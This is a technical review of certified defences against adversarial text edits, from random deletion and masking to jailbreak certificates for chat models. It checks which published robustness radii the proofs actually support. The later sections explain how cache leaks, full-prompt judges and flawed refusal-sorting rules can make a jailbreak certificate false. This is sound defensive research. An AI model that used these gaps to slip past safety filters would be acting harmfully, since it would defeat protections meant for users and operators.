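### Deleting tokens instead of masking them

Masking fails against insertions because the masks show where the hidden tokens were. Huang and colleagues therefore delete the tokens and close the gaps. Their method, RS-Del, deletes each token independently with probability p_del, so the retention rate is 1 − p_del on average. A copy that keeps only "scores" and "penalty" reads "scores penalty", whether or not the headline also contained "now".

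The proof uses the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest list of tokens that occurs in both in the same order. When the attacker inserts "now" into the headline, this subsequence is the original headline. Any copy made only of tokens from the subsequence could have come from either text. The proof then calculates how much of the vote these shared copies account for in each text, which depends on how the attacker changed the original.

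If he inserts m tokens, every copy of the original can also come from the altered text, provided that the random deletion removes all m insertions. This happens with probability p_del^m, so the leading label keeps a share of at least

p_A × p_del^m

If he removes m tokens, every copy of the shortened text is one that the original could have produced by losing the same m tokens at random. Such copies make up a fraction p_del^m of the original's copies. The other labels have a total share of 1 − p_A, and in the worst case all of it falls within that fraction. The leading label's share on the shortened text is therefore at least

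1 − (1 − p_A) / p_del^m

If he replaces m tokens, the random deletion has to remove the m old tokens from one text and the m new ones from the other. The leading label keeps at least

p_A − (1 − p_del^m)

This last formula is the bound for independent masking, with P0 = p_del^m. Huang and colleagues prove that it also holds for any mixture of m insertions, deletions and replacements. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of such edits that turns one into the other. If the vote shares stay the same, a defender who switches from masking to deletion can therefore certify the same radius against insertions and deletions as well as replacements. The vote shares may change, because the base classifier can no longer tell that "scores" and "penalty" had a word between them.

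With p_del = 0.9 and a vote share of 0.95, as in the earlier 100-token example, the certificate covers any five edits. It covers six if the attacker can only insert tokens, and 21 if he can only remove them. Removing tokens is a weak attack because the base classifier has already given the right label to most copies with far more tokens missing. The paper's summary table of these formulas lists the edits that turn the altered text back into the original, so its row for insertions applies to an attacker who deletes.

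Unlike the bound for ablation, the bound for edit distance isn't known to be the best possible. Huang and colleagues found the Neyman–Pearson argument intractable there and used a looser bound, so a better proof might certify more edits from the same votes.

### What RS-Del achieves and costs

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on MalConv, a neural network that reads a program file byte by byte and decides whether it is malicious. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, it classified 96.5% of the files in one data set correctly, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network. Certified accuracy was 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. They consider this distance relevant because, when they scanned a sample of files with hand-written detection rules, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. However, the median certified radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of the file size.

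Accuracy fell as the median radius grew. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median radius to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. On a second data set, built from files submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal, accuracy was 92.1% at a median radius of 22 bytes and 86.9% at 68 bytes.

Certification takes on the order of a thousand runs of the network per file. Each run needs less compute than usual because the input is shorter, which is an advantage over masking. The defender also has to retrain the network on randomly shortened files.

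RS-Del was also tested against six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and most of the files they produced were far outside the certified radius. Four of the six attacks still succeeded less often against RS-Del than against the ordinary network. For one attack with no previously known defence, the success rate was 20 percentage points lower. These results suggest that deletion also makes evasion harder beyond the radius, though not for the other two attacks.

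For a short chat message with a 20-token suffix, deletion requires a lower vote share than padding, but not enough to make certification practical. At a retention rate of 2%, the insertion formula requires a vote share above 0.749. Padding with two positions kept, which shows the same average amount of the message, requires 0.862. But at 2% retention, a copy of an 80-token message contains 1.6 tokens on average, and 20% of the copies are blank. Unless the blank copies happen to get the right label, the base classifier would have to label about 93% of the others correctly.

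### Deletion rates that depend on length

A 2% retention rate is far too low for a short message but reasonable for a long article. CERT-ED, which applies RS-Del to text, uses one deletion rate for all inputs. *AdaptDel*, a 2025 paper by the group behind RS-Del, uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts. In the paper's experiments, texts longer than average keep about the same number of tokens regardless of length, while shorter texts keep a fixed proportion.

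Suppose the average text has 100 tokens and the defence keeps ten of them. It then also keeps ten tokens of a 400-token article, so the deletion rate is 97.5% instead of 90%. By the formula for replacements, the ceiling on the certified radius rises from six changes to 27. As before, this helps only if ten tokens are enough to classify the longer text.

A variable deletion rate makes the proof harder because an attacker who adds tokens to the article also raises the rate for all its other tokens. A copy that could come from either the original or the altered article is then no longer equally likely to come from each, even after allowing for the insertions, and the difference depends on how many tokens the copy shows. The proof has to assume that the leading label's votes come from the copies that lose the most probability. Finding that worst case is a knapsack problem (filling a fixed capacity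 with items of different weights and values), and a simple greedy rule gives a valid bound.

The bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their common part, so the certification algorithm doesn't have to search through actual texts. For each radius, it tries every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to that radius, and it stops when a combination could let the runner-up catch up. As printed, the algorithm returns the radius at which this happens. The correct value is the previous radius, which is what the accompanying text says it returns.

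The paper tests the method with the language model RoBERTa on restaurant and film reviews, spam detection and unreliable-news detection. Compared with CERT-ED and RanMASK, the adaptive methods increased the average certified radius by more than 50%, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two percentage points. The gains came mostly from long texts. Results were mixed for the shorter half of the Yelp restaurant reviews.

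The main result is an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts that a certificate covers. This amounts to only roughly five extra edits, because the number of possible texts multiplies with each edit. In a 300-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, going from five replacements to ten increases the number by about 31 orders of magnitude.

Each text takes 5,000 runs of the base model, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it. The stronger variant, AdaptDel+, also requires using the training data to find the best number of tokens to keep for each range of text lengths.

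### Paraphrase

Edit distance handles an inserted word, but not a rewritten sentence. For example, "Striker scores late penalty kick" could become "Forward converts spot kick in stoppage time". The meaning is nearly the same, but the headlines share only the word "kick". Turning the first into the second takes at least six edits, which is more than the number of words in the original.

No retention rate allows a certificate against an attacker who can change half the tokens. Even a copy that shows a single token will show a changed one half the time, so no vote share is high enough. Random deletion reaches its limit at a smaller fraction of changed tokens, because very high deletion rates produce mostly blank copies. By the replacement formula, if the attacker can replace a quarter of the tokens, no deletion rate allows a certificate for any label other than the one that blank copies receive.

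*AdaptDel* lists this among its limitations, describing edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A single edit can also reverse the meaning, as in the earlier example of "scores" and "misses". A synonym certificate such as SAFER's comes closer to covering paraphrases, because it allows every word to change. But each new word must replace a listed synonym, and someone who rewrites a sentence usually changes the word order as well.

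## What does the proof require of the classifier?

The proof limits the attacker to a few replaced tokens, but it makes only one assumption about the base classifier. If two texts have the same tokens in the kept positions, the base classifier must respond to both ablated copies in the same way. A deterministic classifier must return the same label for both, and a classifier that involves chance must return each label with the same probability. Levine and Feizi rely on this when they equate the votes from subsets that miss every changed pixel. Cheng and colleagues state it as an axiom for language models. If the texts x and x′ agree wherever the mask M leaves a token visible, then

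f(x, M) = f(x′, M)

where f is the model's output.

Huang and colleagues need only send inputs to the base classifier and receive its answers, so it could run behind a commercial interface. It doesn't have to be accurate, respond smoothly to small changes or have a particular architecture. Even a program that labels every text "sport" meets the requirement. Its votes are always unanimous, so with ten of 100 tokens kept, every text gets the largest possible radius, six changes. Accuracy matters because it determines whether the right label wins the vote and by how much.

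In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) assumed more about classifiers built from decision trees and obtained tighter guarantees for them.

A system can violate the condition without any visible sign, because the defender calculates the radius from the votes and the formula and cannot tell from either whether a hidden token influenced a label.

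### Four ways to hide a token

The table shows what the model receives when a copy of the football headline keeps only "scores" and "penalty".

| Method | Input to the model | Keeps original positions? | Shows which tokens are genuine? | Needs access to the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask symbol | · scores · penalty · | yes | yes | no |
| Deletion | scores penalty | no | yes | no |
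| Attention mask | all five words, with three cut off from attention | yes | yes | yes |
| Random replacement | river scores seven penalty blue | yes | no | no |

A mask symbol works because it is the same whatever word it covers. The choice of symbol affects accuracy but not the proof. Levine and Feizi stored each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0). When they instead filled missing pixels with the average grey of the training images, the median radius fell from 8 to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy dropped by about half a percentage point on each. An attacker who types the mask symbol into his own message gains no more than he would from any other token, since it counts as one changed token.

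The proof fails if the filler depends on the word it hides. If the defender replaced hidden words with synonyms, "striker" might become "forward" and "broker" might become "dealer", and the two copies would no longer match.

Deletion preserves the order of the remaining tokens and changes only the distances between them, although Cheng and colleagues reject it, arguing that it causes the model to misinterpret the order. The changed distances may reduce accuracy, but the proof still holds. Deletion also shortens the input. For a one-megabyte program file with 90% of the bytes hidden, Huang and colleagues needed 0.07 seconds to run their network on 1,000 shortened copies and 0.35 seconds on 1,000 masked ones. Creating the copies took much longer, about 10 seconds with deletion and 15 with masking.

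### Random replacement

Lee and colleagues keep each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with another possible value chosen uniformly at random. Applied to text, this could put the word "broker" into a copy of the original headline. Every copy could then have come from either headline, but with different probabilities. The proof ranks the copies by likelihood ratio, as the Neyman–Pearson argument does for ablation. It still requires the classifier to treat a given copy the same way whichever headline it came from.

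With 10% of the values kept and 256 possible values, certifying one change takes a vote share of 0.596 for random replacement and 0.600 for ablation. The difference in results comes mainly from the votes themselves, because under random replacement the classifier can't tell which values are genuine. Levine and Feizi found a best median radius on ImageNet of 16 pixels for ablation and 1 for random replacement, compared with 8 and 4 on MNIST. The ImageNet figures understate the gap, because Lee and colleagues count a pixel's three colour channels separately, so their radius of 1 covers only one channel of one pixel. Jia and colleagues converted both methods to whole pixels and, with five changed pixels on ImageNet, measured a certified accuracy of 58.6% for ablation and 7.0% for random replacement.

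Levine and Feizi attribute the gap to how much information each copy gives about the original image. They consider a colour image with 150,528 values of eight bits each and a classifier with a vote share of 0.596. To certify one changed value, ablation can keep 14,521 values and random replacement can keep 10%, or about 15,053 on average. The ablated copy gives 14,521 × 8 = 116,168 bits of information. The copy with random replacements gives only about 50,590 bits, although it contains slightly more original values on average. These figures are only illustrative, because the calculation assumes that every possible image is equally likely, which is far from true of photographs.

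The same calculation suggests that random replacement, compared with masking, loses a smaller share of the information in text than in images. With 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a retention rate of 10%, an ablated copy carries about 156 bits and a copy with random replacements about 109. Uncertainty about which values are genuine removes roughly half a bit per position in both text and images, but a genuine token carries 15.6 bits, compared with 8 for a colour value. Random words may still mislead a language model in ways that mask symbols would not, but they have the practical advantage of requiring no special symbol. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives certificates for both masking and random replacement and applies them to detectors of harmful prompts.

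In theory, random replacement avoids the ceiling on the radius, as Gaussian noise does, because every copy could have come from the original or the altered text. But this advantage is hard to use. For the 100-token text with 10% of the tokens kept, ablation can't certify seven changes. Random replacement with a vocabulary of 50,000 could, but only if the vote share were above about 0.99994. Proving that at α = 0.001 would take about 110,000 sampled copies, all with the same label.

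### Hiding a token inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update the lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates a score for every position that a given position can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In a causal transformer such as Llama, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

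To hide a token, the software must give it zero attention weight at every later position. Cheng and colleagues do this by setting the token's column to zero in a table of permitted connections. Each layer has several attention heads, which are sets of weights that work in parallel, and the block must apply to every head in every layer. If it applied only in the first layer, later layers could still pass on information about the token, because the hidden position keeps its own list of numbers.

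The software also has to remove the hidden token's score before it calculates the weights. Suppose two visible tokens and one hidden token have equal scores, so each gets a weight of one third. If the software sets the hidden token's weight to zero after this calculation, each visible token keeps its one third. But if the attacker replaces the hidden word with one whose score is higher by 2, the standard formula gives each visible token a weight of only 0.11, so the hidden word still affects the result. Removing its score first gives each visible token a weight of one half in both cases.

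A hidden position still contains its own word, so the classifier must not take its answer from that position. A chat model starts its answer from the last token of the formatting, which is visible in every copy. A classifier that averages over all positions must leave out the hidden ones. If the model generates several tokens, the hidden positions must stay blocked for all of them.

Llama encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's place in the sequence. The attention score for a pair of tokens therefore depends on the distance between them. Hidden tokens keep their places, so "scores" and "penalty" remain two places apart. If the software numbers only the visible tokens, the model loses the original distances, but the proof still holds.

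### How hidden tokens can leak

Language models save time by storing each token's intermediate results, called keys and values, in a cache. Running the whole message through the model once and reusing the cache for every copy would invalidate the certificate. In the altered headline, "penalty" draws on "broker" in the first layer, so its stored keys and values in the second layer already differ from those for the original headline. Blocking attention to "broker" afterwards doesn't change them. An attacker who alters the first word of a message can influence everything after it, and the change may reach every copy.

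Cheng and colleagues cache only the fixed part of the prompt. They argue that its tokens appear in every copy, so the system can compute their keys and values once. This is safe for the operator's instructions, which come before the user's message, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones in a causal transformer. But chat formatting usually adds fixed tokens after the message to end the user's turn and open the model's. The keys and values of these tokens can differ between copies because they depend on everything visible before them.

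The effect depends on how the system fills the cache. If it computes the closing tokens from the full prompt, every hidden word can influence them, and the model begins its answer at that point. If it computes them from the fixed tokens alone, as the printed algorithm suggests, nothing leaks, but the closing tokens then contain no information from the user's message. Caching only the part before the message and recomputing the closing tokens for each copy avoids both problems. Cheng and colleagues report no test for leaks.

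Hidden tokens can also affect the label after the model has answered. In their attack experiments, Cheng and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, to sort responses into refusals and compliance. They don't specify whether it also received the prompt. If a judge like this supplied the votes and received the full prompt, every changed token could affect every vote. It would be safe to give the judge only the response, or the response and the ablated copy that produced it.

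Any processing of the full text before ablation, including spelling correction and tokenization, creates the same risk. Small differences in tokenization can matter a lot. When Chen and colleagues attacked a Llama model protected by a filter, the success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3% if the tokens used to design the attack didn't match those the model received. A defender who counts changes in words should therefore hide words before tokenizing the rest, so that a hidden word can't affect how its neighbours are split.

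To check for leaks, a defender can choose a subset, replace all the hidden tokens with random ones and compare the model's output probabilities before and after. The probabilities should match exactly if the hardware and settings are the same. A mismatch suggests a leak, but testing a few texts without finding one doesn't rule it out.

### Which kinds of randomness are harmless?

Language models often sample each word of their answer from a probability distribution, so the same ablated copy may produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. The proof still holds if each run makes independent random choices, and Lee and colleagues allow for this randomness in their definition of a classifier. A copy that produces a refusal on 90% of runs contributes 0.9 of a vote. If the copy hides every changed token, it contributes the same 0.9 after the attack, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

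The defender still has to draw a new subset for every run. Running 100 copies ten times each doesn't provide 1,000 independent votes, and with a deterministic classifier it only repeats each answer ten times. If all the answers agree, a defender who counts them as 1,000 independent votes would calculate a lower limit of 0.993 and certify six changes in the 100-token text. The 100 copies justify a limit of only 0.933, which certifies five changes.

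If several runs share a random choice, the actual error probability can be far higher than α, the accepted one. Suppose a service randomly picks one of two versions of a model for each message and uses it for all 1,000 copies. One version labels every copy harmful and the other labels only 20% of them harmful, so the overall share is 0.6. Even if α is one in a thousand, the defender will get a unanimous sample half the time and certify six changes, although a share of 0.6 can't certify even one.

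Memory that carries over between runs breaks the invariance condition. If the defender submits all the copies in one chat conversation, the model can use words from earlier copies. With 10% of the tokens visible in each copy, about 90% of the text will have appeared after 22 copies. A similar problem arises if the model's random seed is calculated from the full message, because changing a hidden word would change the seed. An attacker who could predict the result could look for a change that produces the label they want. If the provider updates the model, certificates calculated before the update also become invalid.

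Jia and colleagues assume a deterministic base classifier in the theorem that gives their certified radius. Their conclusion that vote shares alone can't support a larger radius also applies to random classifiers, because a certificate for random classifiers must also cover deterministic ones. But their rounding step is not valid for random classifiers, because it assumes that each subset contributes a whole vote. In the earlier example with one word per copy, rounding 0.65 up to 0.8 certified one change. If the classifier answers "sport" 65% of the time on every copy, the true share is 0.65, and one change could reduce it to 0.45.

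Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction, deriving one bound for base functions that can give a copy any value within a fixed range, such as a probability, and a tighter one for functions that give only 0 or 1. Only the first bound therefore applies to a detector with random answers.

### Turning generated text into a label

A majority vote works only if the same output occurs often. The limit on how far vote shares can move holds even with infinitely many possible outputs, but 1,000 ablated copies of a chat prompt might produce 1,000 differently worded responses, none with more than a tiny share of the vote. The defender therefore sorts the responses into a finite set of labels before counting them. Cheng and colleagues use two labels, refusal and compliance. For a multiple-choice question, the labels could be the answer letters.

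The sorting rule becomes part of the base classifier. It can be another model or a simple check for specific phrases, like the word-based judge that Chen and colleagues use to identify refusals in their attack experiments. The proof holds for either if the rule stays the same and receives no hidden tokens. But if the rule mislabels responses, the certificate can guarantee the wrong label. Suppose the rule treats every response that begins with an apology as a refusal, and the model apologises and then gives instructions for making a weapon. The certificate would guarantee the label "refusal" for a prompt that gets a dangerous answer.

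The rule also has to label every response, including nonsense, because discarding responses can produce a false certificate. Suppose that 45% of the copies produce refusals, 5% produce compliance and 50% produce gibberish, which is plausible if the model receives only a tenth of the message. If the defender discarded the gibberish, refusals would make up 90% of the remaining responses, which would seem enough to certify the 100-token text against four changes. But four changes can affect 34.8% of all the copies. If those copies switched from refusal to compliance, refusals would fall to 10.2% and compliance would rise to 39.8%, reversing the result.

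When the certified label is "refusal", the operator can send a fixed message, but when it is "compliance", the operator still has to produce an answer. Running the model on the full message gives it all the context but also every token the attacker changed, and the certificate doesn't cover the response. The operator could instead send the response generated from one of the copies that voted for compliance, but the model would have received only a fraction of the message. That copy might also contain a changed token, as 41.6% of all copies do when the attacker changes five tokens in the 100-token text.

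## How many changed words have been certified in text classification?

In Levine and Feizi's MNIST experiments, the best trade-off between accuracy and the ceiling on the radius came with 40 or 45 of the 784 pixels visible, which gave the largest median radius, 8 pixels. The median fell to 4 with 100 pixels visible.

The peak arises because each extra visible pixel raises the vote share needed to certify a given radius. The majority condition implies that certifying four changed pixels requires a vote share above 0.60 with 20 pixels visible, 0.71 with 45 and 0.92 with 100. Up to about 45 pixels, the classifier's share of correct votes rises faster than the requirement. After that, it already labels most copies correctly and has few votes left to gain.

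Photographs were harder. On CIFAR-10, the median radius peaked at 7 pixels with 50 or 75 of the 1,024 pixels visible, and even with 75 visible, accuracy was only 78.3%, compared with 93.0% for an unprotected network. On ImageNet, the best median was 16 pixels, with 1,000 of 50,176 visible. It was low mainly because the classifier labelled only 61% of images correctly, and both medians count a wrongly labelled image as worse than a radius of 0. Among correctly labelled ImageNet images, the median was 33, one below the calculated ceiling of 34 for that retention rate.

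### Five words on AG News and two on SST2

Zeng and colleagues found the same trade-off in text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on AG News and on the film-review sentences of SST2, with a fixed percentage of words masked in each text. AG News items average 43 words and fall into four topics. They certified 1,000 test texts from each dataset, using 1,000 masked copies of each text to choose the label and 5,000 to estimate its vote share, with α at 5%.

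The best median radius was 5 words on AG News, with 90% or 95% of the words hidden, and 2 words on SST2, with 70% or 80% hidden. A median of 5 means certified accuracy was at least 50% with five words changed. All these figures use RanMASK's estimate of β, which does not give a sound certificate. The table compares the AG News results with the calculated ceiling for a text of 43 words.

| Words hidden | Accuracy | Reported median radius | Ceiling for 43 words |
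|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 12 |

In the first four rows, the reported median is one above the ceiling. The likely cause is the error in RanMASK's printed algorithm, which makes each radius one too large. β can't explain the difference because it doesn't affect the ceiling. Subtracting one from every median brings all the rows within the ceiling and changes the headline results to four words on AG News and one on SST2.

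Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) later replicated RanMASK on AG News in *CERT-ED* and obtained similar results. With 80%, 90% and 95% of the words hidden, their medians were 2, 4 and 4, compared with the 3, 5 and 5 that Zeng and colleagues had reported. The similarity isn't conclusive, because the replication used newly trained models, 4,000 copies per certificate instead of 5,000, and the entire test set.

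Replacing the estimate of β with the plain bound would lower the original figures again. Suppose a 43-word text with four words visible passes RanMASK's test for four changes but fails it for five. Its vote share is then between about 0.75 and 0.84. The plain bound requires a share of 0.76 to certify three changes and 0.834 to certify four, so it would certify three over most of that range. For a 20-word review with four words visible, a similar calculation gives a sound radius of 1 or 0.

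Certification also reduced accuracy more on SST2. Accuracy fell from 92.4% with 20% of the words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden. With 90% hidden it was 49.6%, no better than chance for two labels. Zeng and colleagues concluded that a model can't be trained at that rate, because most copies hide the few sentiment words.

### Masking and deletion on five data sets

*CERT-ED* tests more broadly how many changes can be certified, using five data sets and two ways of hiding words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues compared RanMASK with their own method, which deletes words at random, as RS-Del deletes bytes, and extends RS-Del's certificate to more than two labels. Both methods used RoBERTa, counted whole words and had the same training settings. The data sets were AG News, IMDB film reviews, Spam-assassin emails, and two collections for detecting unreliable news, LUN and SatNews. The table gives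 the results with 90% of the words hidden.

| Data set | Average words | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, deletion | Median radius, masking | Median radius, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 4 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
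| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 4 | 5 |

The methods' accuracy figures can be compared directly because they involve no attacker. Deletion was 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than masking on the four data sets with long texts. Huang and colleagues suggest that hundreds of mask symbols may confuse the model. The gap was largest on IMDB with 95% of the words hidden, where masking scored 50.0%, no better than chance, and deletion scored 85.6%.

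Masking did better on AG News. Huang and colleagues point out that it preserves the text's length and the positions of the visible words, which may help the classifier when the text is short. Another likely reason is that random deletion leaves a varying number of words. At a 90% rate, masking always keeps four words of a 38-word text. Deletion also keeps about four on average, but almost 10% of the copies are expected to keep one word or none.

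The radii are not directly comparable, because a masking radius covers only replacements. In one example, the Clare attack inserted words into a spam email, producing a text at edit distance 2. The deletion certificate covered this attack because its radius was 3.

Huang and colleagues compare the guarantees by counting how many different texts each certificate covers, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 words. On Spam-assassin, where both radii are 6, the median deletion certificate covers about 15 times as many texts. Because the radii are equal, this difference comes from the threat model.

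On SatNews with 95% of the words hidden, the median number of texts covered was about 10^47 for masking, with a radius of 7, and 10^55 for deletion, with a radius of 8. For a text of 385 words, going from seven replacements to eight multiplies the number by about 10^6.4, so most of the difference comes from the extra word. The rest comes from allowing insertions and deletions.

Huang and colleagues also report that certification was about three times as fast with deletion as with masking, and that each pass through the training data took between a fifth and a half as long.

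### Why a spam email certifies more changes than a film review

Spam-assassin emails and IMDB reviews have almost the same average length, but when 90% of the words are hidden, the median certified radius is 6 for the emails and 2 for the reviews. The next table gives the deletion results at other rates, with the ceiling calculated from the formula for independent deletion.

| Data set | 70% deleted | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
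|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 1 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 |
| AG News | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| IMDB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| LUN | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| SatNews | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 16 |

With 70% of the words deleted, the median on every data set reaches the ceiling, so a better classifier could not have raised it. The Spam-assassin and LUN medians stay at the ceiling up to 90%, so the votes for a typical text are nearly unanimous even when the classifier sees a tenth of the words. The IMDB median falls below the ceiling at 80%, where it is limited by the quality of the votes.

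The data sets differ in how widely the evidence for the label is spread through the text. Huang and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective or on the presence of "not", whereas fake-news detection relies on features of the whole text. A review whose sentiment is determined by two sentences may contain 200 other words that don't help the classifier.

The hypergeometric formula can estimate how many clue words, each enough to identify the topic, a text needs for certification, if the clue words take the place of the changed ones in the formula. Suppose that a news item has 43 words, that each copy shows four of them, and that the base classifier labels a copy correctly if it shows at least one clue and wrongly otherwise. With one clue in the text, only 9% of the copies show it. With five clues, 40% of the copies show at least one, and with 15 clues, 83% do. Certifying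 four changes by the plain bound requires a vote share above 0.834, which 15 clues just provide. About a third of the words in this example must therefore be clues.

Longer texts improve RanMASK's accuracy under attack in some tasks but not in others. Zeng and colleagues tested it against TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. On AG News, accuracy under attack rose from 30.4% for items of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% for items of more than 50 words. On SST2, it stayed between about 12% and 15% at every length. They suggest that longer news items contain more topic words, while longer review sentences contain hardly any more sentiment words.

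The certificates follow a similar pattern on AG News. Huang and colleagues divided the test texts into four groups by length. At a 90% deletion rate, their counts of covered texts convert to a median radius of 2 words for the shortest group, which averages 27 words, and 4 words for the longest, which averages 51.

With 99% of the words deleted, AG News items are usually blank, and the accuracy of 25.05% is about what guessing among four topics would achieve. At the same rate, a LUN article of average length keeps fewer than three words, yet the smoothed classifier labels 86.9% of articles correctly, with a median radius of 19. Much of the vocabulary evidently correlates with the label. A classifier can't assess an article's claims from so few words, so this certificate covers classification by style or subject matter rather than by truth.

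### What training on masked text contributes

A model trained only on complete texts may perform poorly when 90% of a text's words are missing. This lowers the vote shares and so the radius, although the proof still holds. Zeng and colleagues therefore fine-tune the base classifier on texts with words hidden in the same way as during certification, as do Huang and colleagues. BERT-like models start with an advantage because their pretraining already involved masked words.

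Hiding words in training can improve accuracy on unaltered texts. On IMDB, RanMASK with 30% of the words hidden was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary RoBERTa. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because the ordinary model relies too much on words that have little to do with the label. Under the ceiling, however, no certificate is possible with only 30% of the words hidden.

A classifier can overfit its training images even when they are randomly masked. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's base classifier almost never received the same ablated image twice, but with 75 pixels visible it correctly classified 99.3% of the ablated training images and only 74.1% of the ablated test images, a gap they had not expected. A larger network reduced the gap only slightly, with 99.1% accuracy in training and 75.2% in testing.

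Fine-tuning a large language model may be too expensive, or impossible if its provider doesn't give access to the parameters. Zhang and colleagues proposed self-denoising as a substitute. In this method, the language model repairs masked copies of the input before classifying them. They gave Alpaca no further training, and instead used worked examples in the prompt to show it how to fill in the missing words fluently while keeping the sentence's meaning.

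Wrong guesses can lower the vote share, but they don't invalidate the proof as long as the model receives nothing except the masked copy.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-denoising with RanMASK on the same untrained Alpaca and found that self-denoising had higher certified accuracy at every level they tested, from 1% to 10% of the words changed. With 5% changed, they report an improvement of 11.5% on SST2 and 26.3% on AG News. These are probably relative gains, not percentage points, since they elsewhere describe a rise from 57.0% to 64.5% as an improvement of 13.2%. Both methods use RanMASK's certification procedure, so the comparison is useful for judging the repair step, but the absolute accuracies depend on that procedure's unsound estimate of β.

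Self-denoising also improved on RanMASK's accuracy on unaltered texts. On SST2, Alpaca alone scored 89%, RanMASK 84% and self-denoising 90%. On AG News, they scored 85%, 82% and 84% respectively.

Repairing each copy requires an additional run of the language model. The model also has to generate the filled-in sentence word by word, whereas it can give a classification in a single word. Zhang and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation but give no measurements. With thousands of copies per text, repair could easily take longer than classification.

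They also mention trying several masking rates for a given text and number of changes. This would need care in a deployed system, because each masking rate defines a different smoothed classifier. If the system picks the rate based on the text, an altered text could lead it to pick a different rate, and the original certificate would not apply.

### High scores against attacks without a certificate

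Most of these papers also report accuracy under real attacks, which can be much higher than the certificates guarantee. Zeng and colleagues found that TextFooler reduced the accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa on AG News to 15.8%, while RanMASK with 90% of the words hidden kept 55.1%. With BERT as the base model, RanMASK kept 51.9% with 90% of the words hidden and 68.6% with only 5% hidden. By calculation, when only 5% are hidden, a single changed word appears in about 95% of the copies, so the certified radius is 0.

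This happens because of how TextFooler searches. It alters one word at a time and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence in the right label. When only 5% of the words are hidden, the copies are nearly identical and the model gives almost all of them the same label, so a single change rarely moves the vote and the attack has little to guide its search. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the model's raw scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under attack fell to 13.2% with 5% hidden and only to 47.3% with 90% hidden. They recommend the averaged scores for testing a defence, although they expect voting to work well in deployment.

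A further variant for SST2 masked words more often if a language model considered them unlikely in context, since an attacker's replacements tend to stand out. This raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 12.9% to 23.4%. The improvement is not certified, because the probability of drawing each subset now depends on the words in the text. An attacker who replaces a word also changes these probabilities, so the hypergeometric count no longer applies.

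A method can also resist attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. In Huang and colleagues' tests on AG News, masking kept 77.3% accuracy against Clare and deletion kept 67.9%, although only deletion has a certificate against inserted words. The gap is partly due to the test's time limit of ten minutes per text for each attack. Because deletion is faster, Clare queried it about 8,900 times on average, compared with about 4,300 for masking.

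### Certifying a search ranking

*RobustMask*, from December 2025, applies random masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a document to move it up the results. A neural ranking model gives each document a relevance score for a query and sorts the documents by score. The certificate is meant to guarantee that no document ranked below the top K can enter the top K if the attacker replaces at most R of its words. It does not guarantee that the documents already in the top K belong there.

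*RobustMask* turns ranking into classification by comparing documents in pairs. It makes many masked copies, has the model judge for each one which document is more relevant, and takes a vote. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and passages, this lowered two standard measures of ranking quality by only 1% to 2%. The success rate of the PRADA attack fell from 57.4% to 16.7%. *RobustMask* reports certified top-ten results for 58% of queries (a measure called CRQ), compared with 9.5% for CertDR, an earlier method that covers only synonym replacements.

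Its most striking claim is that it certifies more than 20% of the top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of a document's text. This is hard to reconcile with the ceiling. If an attacker can replace 30% of the words, a random pair of words avoids all the replacements at most 49% of the time, so a majority vote can be certified only if each copy shows a single word of the document. The plain bound would then require more than 80% of these one-word copies to favour the right document. An estimate of β like RanMASK's would lower the requirement to about 71%, but it would still not allow a certificate with two words visible.

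## Does the certificate hold up for jailbreaks of large language models?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. In February 2026, Cheng and colleagues claimed unusually large certificates against jailbreaks. They reported that, for the median prompt, no change of up to 28 tokens could alter the verdict of their version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their proof doesn't support that figure, which is for copies that each keep 10% of the user's message. At that rate, the bound allows at most six changes, however good the model is. They also reported medians of 15 and 8 tokens with 50% and 70% of the message kept, but the bound allows no changes at either rate.

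### Tuning a chat model on incomplete prompts

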